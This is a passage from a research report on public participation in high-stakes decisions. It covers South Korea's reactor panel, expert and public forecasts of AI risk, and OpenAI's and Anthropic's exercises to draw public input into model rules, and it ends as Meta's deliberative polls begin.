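The panel could still have reasoned well or badly. The 1,600 billion won could not be recovered and should not have affected the choice, but it was sensible to consider that finishing the reactors would require only about 70% of the work of building new ones. The vote doesn't show which consideration moved people, or whether specialists on both sides thought the participants had understood the evidence. Moon asked supporters of his pledge to respect the result, but they could do that and still think the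 panel had misunderstood the science.

Later events are little help in judging the panel's recommendation. The reactors were due to start operating in March 2021 and March 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*, but The Asia Business Daily describes citizens still observing their construction in 2022. The delay affects the reactors' value, but it doesn't show that stopping would have been better, and years of safe operation wouldn't prove the panel right either. The direct cost of the consultation is easier to judge. The operator expected the three-month suspension to cost about 100 billion won, or about 6% of what it had already spent. Whether that was good value depends on how likely the government was to make a worse decision without the panel, which nobody knows.

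### Objections to the panels

Organisers influence a panel's answer by choosing its question. The Cambridge board was asked whether P3 research might harm public health, and it declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its remit. The answer might have been different if the city had asked whether people should alter living things at all. But eight residents could hope to investigate the risk of laboratory leaks in four months, and a broader question might have produced little more than their opinions.

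In South Korea, the main question was whether to finish two partly built reactors, and the campaigners at Environmental Progress celebrated the panel's support for finishing them as a landslide for nuclear power. But the committee also asked about the future of nuclear power, and more participants wanted to reduce the country's reliance on it than wanted to maintain or expand it. It was consistent to want to finish these two reactors and build fewer later. Moon kept his policy of phasing out nuclear power, which fits both answers better than either camp's slogans did. If the committee had asked only about construction, he might have abandoned a policy that most of the panel supported.

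Critics also worry that the better-funded side will win. Cambridge Day says the scientists in favour of gene splicing had the more polished argument and that the existing data was on their side. Universities can prepare witnesses far more easily than volunteers can, but a side may also sound convincing because it is right. The board's long questioning gave it some chance to tell the difference, and the board imposed restrictions the universities had not wanted. The Korean committee gave each side its own chapter and lectures, which made their time with the participants more equal, but the critics of nuclear power still lacked the engineers and operating data of a national industry.

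The objections about time and place are harder to answer. The Diplomat criticised the Korean process for allowing too little time and neglecting people who live near the plant. The sourcebook went out only 15 days before the final session. Ulsan, the city where the reactors stand, has about 1.2 million of South Korea's 51 million inhabitants, so a national sample of 471 would contain only about 11 people from there. Many residents were already worried after an earthquake less than 50 kilometres away, but people who would use the electricity without having to flee an accident could easily outvote them.

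As a follow-up, a citizen monitoring group from the surrounding region began observing construction in 2018. This let local people notice problems but not reopen the decision. Asking only local people doesn't solve the problem either. The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"* reports that 81.4% of residents voted in favour in a later deliberation about the Wolsong nuclear plant. Critics complained that the process was rushed and excluded people in neighbouring Ulsan.

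Finally, a panel can be politically convenient. Vellucci gained from confronting Harvard, and Moon could drop an expensive pledge without taking all the blame. But neither man controlled the outcome, since Vellucci wanted a ban and didn't get it, and Moon had committed himself to the panel's decision before anyone knew how it would vote. Moon may have hoped for either result, and the panel would have given him political cover for both. That cover is a reason to doubt that the consultation took much courage, but it doesn't suggest that the 471 participants chose badly.

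## Forecasts of AI risk by experts, superforecasters and the public

A forecast with a date can be checked against what happens, unlike the South Korean panel's vote, which depended on what people valued. If ordinary people could predict how AI will develop about as well as specialists do, companies would have a reason to ask them for probabilities as well as preferences. The scores so far suggest that they can't, at least not in a quick survey. But specialists have also made large mistakes about AI, and it isn't clear from their scores whose estimate of the gravest risks to believe.

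### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, mostly on fairly short-term geopolitical questions.

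Participants made forecasts alone and then argued in teams, over four months and four stages. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored until then, so the institute also tried paying people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports these forecasts and adds that the two groups disagreed most about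 AI and least about nuclear war.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views by arguing. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which carries less risk of embarrassment when forecasts can't be checked for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

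The format may have been part of the problem. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement remembered slow written exchanges. One typically waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then, and another kept wanting to set up calls. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work together to find questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (roughly extinction or something comparably bad and permanent) by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics put it at 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, although all the participants were domain experts or practised forecasters.

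### How the forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the distance between the middle of a ranking and its 3rd percentile.

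The public's low score may partly reflect trouble with small probabilities. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who gives each such event a 5% chance has an average squared error of 0.0025. One who knows the same facts but gives each event a 30% chance has an average squared error of 0.09, which is 36 times as large. The scoring also favoured people who expected a quiet few years, since those years were quiet in most of the areas the questions covered.

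Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the existing trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster to roughly the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. For short-run forecasts, it therefore makes sense to extend the trend before asking people for their predictions.

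If pooling also improved the public's forecasts by one standard deviation, their median would still be about 0.8 standard deviations below a typical individual participant. The size of that gain is only a guess, but a separate comparison tests whether pooling helps the public. *ForecastBench* (2024), which measures how well AI systems forecast, recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. It also recruited 39 superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports both groups' scores on ForecastBench's general questions.

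The scores are Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The median of the public's answers scored 0.145 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.111, equivalent to missing by 38 and 33 percentage points on every question. The public's median was less accurate even though it drew on about 49 answers per question, compared with about eight for the superforecasters. Using the mean made the public's score worse (0.159), probably because a few extreme answers skewed the average.

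The comparison was unfair to the public, though, because they had only an hour for 20 questions, or three minutes each. The superforecasters had nine days, and for about half of that time they could read one another's reasons and talk. The result is a good guide to what a company would get from an online survey, but a poor one to what the same 500 people could do with a week and some help, which is closer to what a mini-public offers.

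### Everyone underestimated AI

The tournament's AI questions went badly for both specialist groups. This is how much probability each gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
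| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.60 million among experts and 0.32 million among superforecasters. On all these questions, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts. This made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on hydrogen, which may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

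The four AI results aren't independent, because they all came about when AI improved faster than most people expected. They are closer to a single surprise, which would favour the experts over the superforecasters by something like three to one. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would treat the results as independent and overstate the experts' advantage, making the outcomes about 65 times as likely on their view as on the superforecasters'.

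The institute's summary scores the public only across all subjects, so it doesn't show whether the public was any less surprised by AI.

### Why short-run accuracy doesn't settle the long run

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether forecasters' accuracy so far could help in choosing between a 6% and a 1% chance of extinction. It found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, and none was statistically significant.

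This isn't very surprising, because people who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the next few years. A commenter on the announcement quotes the tournament report's finding that those most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. When both groups make the same forecast, its accuracy can't show which group is right about extinction. The questions that did divide people measured how capable AI would become, and someone can be right that AI will win a mathematics medal but wrong that it will kill everyone, or the reverse.

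Waiting until 2101 would do little to show which forecast was better, because extinction would leave nobody to compare them and survival would be only weak evidence. A forecaster who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% gave survival a probability of 0.99, and one who said 6% gave it 0.94. Survival would therefore favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only about 1.05 to 1.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), written before the scores came out, argues for trusting the superforecasters on three grounds: people who were good at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower risks, those who gave high risks showed signs of a pessimistic bias, and the scant evidence on track records leaned towards superforecasters. The near-tie in 2025 weakens the argument from track records. The argument from predicting other people's answers offers some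 support, but knowing what a crowd thinks about AI is a different skill from knowing what AI will do.

There are also reasons to doubt the experts' figure. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worked on extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already think extinction is likely are more inclined to make a career of studying it.

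The public's estimates have a more basic problem, which is that they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey connected with the tournament, the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when it asked for a percentage. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Depending on which result they saw, a reader could conclude either that the public agrees with the experts or that it finds the worry absurd. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, guessed that the wording probably affected tournament participants less, which is plausible.

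### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes early results from the institute's regular survey, which puts the same questions to specialists and the public. Since June 2025 the panel has collected forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the national population, which can correct for differences in characteristics such as age, but not for their greater willingness to keep answering questions about AI.

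In the first three rounds, the public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. But the experts also disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half the variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

The eighth round, in April and May 2026, asked about progress and attitudes. The time horizons in the table come from METR, a research group that measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, in hours of skilled human work.

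| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which AI is as likely as not to do 8-hour tasks 80% of the time (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
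| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. With more than seven months of 2026 left, that result already exceeded the public's median forecast for the year, and the medians of experts and superforecasters were no more than half an hour above it.

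Experts' forecasts on another question proved too low even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts had expected about two in 2026. That makes the miss less dramatic, but it was still an underestimate, like the misses from 2022. Two questions are far too few to rank the groups, and only one of them has a figure for the public.

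Experts seem to be raising their forecasts of AI's importance. On a ten-point scale of AI's importance by 2040, where electricity would be an 8, the experts who answered twice moved from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public only from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and the public is growing, though it is too early to say who is right.

In one early question, panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would eventually say that each description fitted best. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer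 as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. The institute accepted the point and changed its wording.

Critics also complained that even the "slow" description was ambitious, since it had AI handling about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The institute replied that members only had to choose the closest match. Still, the label "slow" may have influenced what members considered normal.

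### Disagreements about facts and about values

The public expects slower AI progress than experts do, and less benefit from it. These views are compatible. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mostly from North America and Europe, found that people have only low to moderate trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and often not much more in governments. Someone with that view could reasonably expect layoffs to happen on schedule but the benefits to come late or go to other people.

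A question about whether AI's impact will be "positive" asks people to forecast the impact and judge it at the same time, so different forecasts, different values or both could explain the gap in attitudes. These explanations are hard to separate. For example, about two thirds of both experts and the public expect AI to make people worse at forming relationships, yet the experts are more positive overall. They may care less about relationships, or they may expect bigger gains elsewhere, as their answers about problem-solving suggest.

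A survey could separate these explanations by asking experts and the public whether they would want the same hypothetical outcome, such as AI permanently putting 5% of workers out of a job and bringing treatments for common diseases forward by ten years. If the two groups gave similar answers, their disagreement would be about what will happen, and better evidence might reduce it. If their answers differed, they would disagree about what they want, which no forecast could settle.

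Self-interest could also affect the answers. When the panel began, 20 of its 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. But self-interest probably isn't the whole explanation, because the superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts, and most of their careers don't depend on AI. Knowledge may matter too, since Dreksler and colleagues report that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, though sometimes more worried about particular risks. They also found that people in China and India were often more positive than people in Britain or the United States, so an American sample can't represent everyone a model will affect.

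### What the public can add to a probability

A company should not average the public's numbers into its own estimate, because whoever words the question would influence the result more than anyone who answers it. Suppose its specialists put the chance of some disaster at 2%, and it gives equal weight to a public survey. If the public answers 5%, the combined estimate is 3.5%, but if the same public answers 1 in 15 million because the question asked for odds, the combined estimate is about 1%.

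People can supply facts that go into a risk estimate without having to name a probability themselves. Suppose a company assumes that 1% of users rely on its chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor, and a careful survey finds that 10% do. If the expected harm is proportional to the number of such users, it is ten times what the company thought. If someone points out a possible failure that the company hadn't listed, specialists can work out how likely it is, though not how much of that risk to accept.

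The public can also supply forecasters. Superforecasters earned the title through their forecasting scores, not their credentials, and many began as volunteers in open tournaments. A company could invite thousands of people to forecast outcomes it will learn within months, such as how many serious incidents users will report after a launch, and then listen to those who do well. The selected group would no longer represent the population, but it wouldn't need to for forecasting.

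An AI company might find that software forecasts as well as people do. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) cites a July 2026 analysis suggesting that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a later contest in which professional forecasters beat a team of bots, but by a margin too small to be significant. However, if a company used its own model to forecast how dangerous its next model would be, the forecast might reproduce the same blind spots, so the company would still need some forecasters who had learned about the world in other ways.

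## Public input to the rules for AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic

How a chatbot should answer a loaded political question depends more on values than on forecasts, so people can have useful opinions about it without a track record in forecasting. OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules for how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Since 2023, each company has taken part in exercises that asked roughly a thousand people what such rules should contain or protect against. In a few cases one can trace the answers to a changed rule, and in one case to a differently trained model.

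### A thousand Americans rank the risks

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input to technology, asked 1,000 Americans what mattered most for making AI safe. As a "committed audience", OpenAI agreed to meet some of the participants and respond to the results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that participants saw two statements at a time, each naming something to ensure, and picked the one they cared about more. They could also add their own statements.

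The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool and participants wrote 44, but all five of the top-ranked statements came from participants. The chance of this would have been about 0.3% if authorship had made no difference. Participants evidently expressed people's concerns better than the organisers had, though partly by being vague. One of the five, that AI "is used to help (not hurt) people", is easy to prefer but gives little guidance on what to do.

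The winning statement was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second, and a call to remove regulations and let AI "run wild" came last. The organisers had hoped to find specific risks that researchers could design tests for. But when they sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance all ranked above every specific kind of harm, the highest of which was misuse.

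The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people categorically reject a "Wild West" approach to AI. The rankings don't support a conclusion that strong, because choosing between pairs of statements shows people's priorities, not what they would accept. Even if most participants had agreed with all 136 statements, one would still have ranked last. Moderators also removed statements they considered impossible to act on, such as one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. A company that intends to build AI regardless may have no use for that opinion, but it answers the question of how much risk to accept, and OpenAI never learned how it would have ranked.

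The organisers made six recommendations: monitor effects after release, develop tests for overreliance, show that usage policies are enforced, share data on how people use the models, explain the technology better, and create more forums for public input. Six participants also discussed their concerns with OpenAI. One said that GPS had stopped people from memorising routes, and that she could see herself becoming dependent on ChatGPT in the same way.

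In a two-paragraph written response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and clearer explanation, noted that it had already discussed the risk in its GPT-4 documentation, and listed projects already under way. It said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but gave no deadlines and didn't say which recommendations it would carry out. The participants had therefore confirmed a risk OpenAI had already identified. They may have led OpenAI to give it higher priority, but the response doesn't show whether they did.

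### Lessons from ten grants

In 2023 OpenAI also gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It published their lessons in January 2024 in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. One team in the Philippines struggled to transcribe its focus groups because speech-recognition software handled Tagalog and other local languages badly. Problems like these could easily distort a survey of 1,000 people by more than its sampling error.

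In every session run by a team called Collective Dialogues, a few people thought it was always wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and majority voting overrode them. The team then looked for rules that opposing groups could support. All the guidelines from its American sessions, including one on vaccine information, won more than 72% support from Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. That level of acceptance is impressive, but it doesn't show that a chatbot following the vaccine guideline would give accurate medical information.

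OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. In February 2025 the company released a major revision of its rules. The announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It said early insights from these studies "directly informed some modifications" but didn't specify which ones, so outsiders couldn't check whether the changes were important.

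### From ranked answers to proposed rules

OpenAI documented its next exercise much better. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published in August of that year, describes a process with five steps:

1. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English.
2. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 invented prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt, explained their choices, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer.
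3. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same four answers according to the Model Spec.
4. OpenAI looked for patterns in the disagreements and turned them into proposed changes. In one version of this step, an AI model drafted proposals and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In another, a researcher drafted them, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them.
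5. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals and adopted, deferred or refused them.

Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, a participant and the model typically disagreed about one of the six pairs formed by each prompt's four answers. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

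Participants never reviewed the Model Spec, so the 80% agreement doesn't measure public approval of it. They saw only answers OpenAI had generated to prompts it had chosen, so they couldn't object to a rule that none of the prompts involved. The model's rankings are also an imperfect measure of what the rules imply. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The model might have agreed with participants fairly often without seeing the rules. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without them. If agreement were still 75%, for example, the Model Spec would account for only 5 of the 80 percentage points.

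Turning rankings into rules required more guesswork. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. But a researcher can also read too much into people's reasons, and OpenAI didn't ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. It could have asked, since 685 of them later returned for another study.

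### What OpenAI adopted, refused and deferred

OpenAI distinguished between clarifying the unclear wording of a principle that participants agreed with and changing the principle itself. It said it was less likely to adopt a change the higher a rule stood in its hierarchy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) places at the top the rules that no user or developer can override, mostly prohibitions on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes, physical harm or lawbreaking. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules with the highest stakes. That seems reasonable for this exercise, because ranking chatbot answers is a poor way to assess a rule about biological weapons.

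Two secondary accounts describe the main decisions. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), from a company that sells AI services, gives the original and revised wording for one change OpenAI adopted. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of what OpenAI adopted and what it didn't.

| Proposal | Decision in August 2025 | OpenAI's reason | What happened next |
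|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign | Adopted | It clarified an existing principle | OpenAI promised to include it in the next Model Spec |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | It could enable individualised political targeting on a large scale | OpenAI's usage rules prohibit individualised or segmented campaign messages |
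| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It fitted OpenAI's existing intentions but needed more research and safeguards | OpenAI announced it for December 2025, then postponed it |

The adopted change was small, because the old rule already allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit people's characteristics to manipulate them. The new wording allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that the subject doesn't matter. This would help a user who wants a speech supporting a named candidate, because the old wording left some doubt about whether the model should write one. Font and colleagues found that Spanish towns were also more likely to adopt proposals that fitted existing policy.

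OpenAI was probably right to refuse tailored political content. Suppose somebody asks for a leaflet to persuade young renters in one town to vote for a rent cap. A participant ranking four answers sees a harmless request from one person, but OpenAI has to consider a campaign that makes ten million such requests, one for each voter. OpenAI acknowledged that participants judged answers in isolation and could approve of erotica without considering children's safety. Its reviewers had a broader view, but they could also have explained the danger of mass targeting to the participants and asked them again. The participants might have changed their minds or suggested a limit on scale that OpenAI had not thought of.

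OpenAI's usage rules, which bind customers, also restrict some of the political content that the revised wording allows the model to write. OpenAI tells campaigns not to build workflows that create or adapt messages at scale, such as campaign emails or social media posts. The August exercise covered the Model Spec but not the usage rules, so it covered only part of what determines how people can use the models in politics.

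OwnYourAI notes that participants' support for allowing erotica matched what OpenAI already intended, so it is hard to credit them with any change in its policy. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, but the company then postponed it. OpenAI had commercial reasons to want the feature whatever the survey found. The company's interests may also have influenced the other decisions, since the Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its three main goals. Refusing to help with political targeting protects both voters and the company's reputation, so this case can't show which OpenAI would put first.

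### Do people's criteria predict what others want?

The same participants had also written criteria for good answers, and OpenAI later tested whether these were useful. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents about 15,000 criteria covering 986 prompts. Each prompt has a full list, averaging about 15 criteria, and a short list of at most four that people had rated highly and that didn't conflict with each other.

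Summarising participants' views in short lists can hide a disagreement. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Neither view made the short list, but a suggestion to use simple analogies did. A decision-maker who read only the short list wouldn't know there was a choice to make about religion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

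To test the criteria, the researchers had a model write new answers to 140 prompts. It wrote some to follow the participants' criteria and others only to be clearer and more helpful. The 685 returning participants and 297 new ones then ranked the answers without any scores. When two answers to a prompt had different scores on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, versus 50% by chance. The criteria predicted the whole group's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the same order.

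These results suggest that the criteria reflect some of what people want, including people who didn't help write them. But a single rule may not satisfy everyone, because individuals often ranked an answer that scored better on the public's criteria below one that scored worse. The study tested criteria for particular prompts, so it doesn't show whether participants would endorse the general rules that OpenAI derived from their earlier answers.

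### Anthropic trains a model on the public's principles

Anthropic went further than a survey and trained a model on principles written by members of the public. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project and used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles. Anthropic's usual list drew on sources such as the UN's human rights declaration. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the public's principles replaced that list.

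The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people who hadn't heard of generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after voting on 30. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training on principles couldn't satisfy, which left 275 statements.

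The researchers didn't simply choose the most popular statements. A program divided participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers then calculated the following score for each statement:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose group A contains 90% of the participants and group B contains the rest. If 95% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement, about 90% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement that 86% of each group supports has less support overall but a score of 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the less popular statement would be included. This protects a small group from being outvoted, but it also excludes principles on which the groups disagree, and a company might want the public's help most with those.

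The researchers set the cut-off there to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. They thought a list of similar length was more likely to work in training. They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

About half the concepts in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, answers that are easy to understand, and adapting to people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often, while Anthropic's concentrated on behaviour to avoid.

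The researchers then trained two models that differed only in the list of principles. People rated helpfulness and harmlessness by talking to two models at once and choosing the better response.

| Measure | Model trained on the public's principles | Model trained on Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
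| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Resemblance to the opinions of US political groups | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |

The public's principles made the model less biased without making it noticeably less capable or helpful. The harmlessness result is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues label the rating "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another. If higher means more harmless, which seems more likely, the model trained on Anthropic's principles did slightly better, by 22 points. The scale works like chess ratings, so a 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

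When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model trained on the public's principles explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political questions, the public's model refused more often, which probably explains why its answers were less like those of real Americans. Both behaviours are consistent with the public's principles, which emphasise objectivity.

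### What the comparison can and can't show

Evidence like this is rare because most decisions happen only once. South Korea couldn't both finish its reactors and abandon them, and a town can't adopt two versions of the same water plan. AI rules are unusually well suited to testing whether public input improves them, because a company can train two models that differ only in their rules and compare the results.

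The experiment does not show that the public's involvement caused the difference in results, because the two lists differed in style as well as authorship. The researchers had removed repetition from the public's list but not from Anthropic's, in which the word "harmless" appears six times. Five employees given the same instructions and the same limit on repetition might have produced a list that reduced bias just as much. Testing this would require training a third model on such a list, and ideally training each model several times to see how much the scores vary by chance.

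The lower bias scores in all nine categories may also come from a single change in how the model answers. The test gives a model questions with too little information to answer and checks whether it responds with a stereotype. A model that answers "I don't know" more often will score better in every category, so the nine results are weaker evidence than nine independent improvements would be. The change is still an improvement if the model gives that answer as often when real users ask such questions.

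Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. Paid raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness, and nobody asked the citizens who had written the list whether they liked the result. The tests covered ordinary chatbot behaviour, so they offer little evidence about whether a list written by the public would help with rare and severe dangers or with deciding whether to release a model.

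### Did later rules change?

Public input had its clearest effect on Anthropic's own rules in March 2024. In its documentation for the Claude 3 models, the company reported adding a principle from its research on Collective Constitutional AI that encouraged respect for disability rights. Its existing list had discouraged discrimination but had no specific focus on accessibility, so the public's contribution filled a gap in the rules for a commercial product. However, Anthropic added one principle rather than adopting the whole public list, even though the model trained on that list had been less biased and about equally capable.

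Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution in January 2026. The company said in its announcement that it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but neither counts as public input.

OpenAI makes a broader claim about public influence in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), which reports that the company has made many changes in response to public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and "democratic inputs". It doesn't specify which changes came from which source. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The October 2025 Model Spec states that humanity should control how people use AI and shape its behaviour, but no one outside OpenAI has a vote on the Spec.

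OpenAI publishes successive versions of the Model Spec, so anyone can compare their wording. But they can't see why a rule changed, or whether staff had already planned the change before hearing from the public. OpenAI could at least list the source of every change. This is practical, because for the political-content rule OpenAI linked the change to a particular exercise and explained why it refused a related change.

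## Deliberative polls on AI for Meta, for a group of companies and for Taiwan

OpenAI's participants ranked chatbot answers without hearing from experts or from one another. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has instead used deliberative polls. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Siu helps run, organised them and has since used the same method with a group of six companies and with Taiwan's government. The method stayed much the same while the decision-maker changed, so comparing these polls shows how much their effect depends on who receives the answers.

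### How a deliberative poll runs

Meta's October 2023 forum on AI chatbots is the best documented of these polls. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how it worked:

1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would like to join an online discussion. About a third were interested.
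2. The organisers invited 3,974 of the interested people and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, which would answer both surveys without discussing anything.
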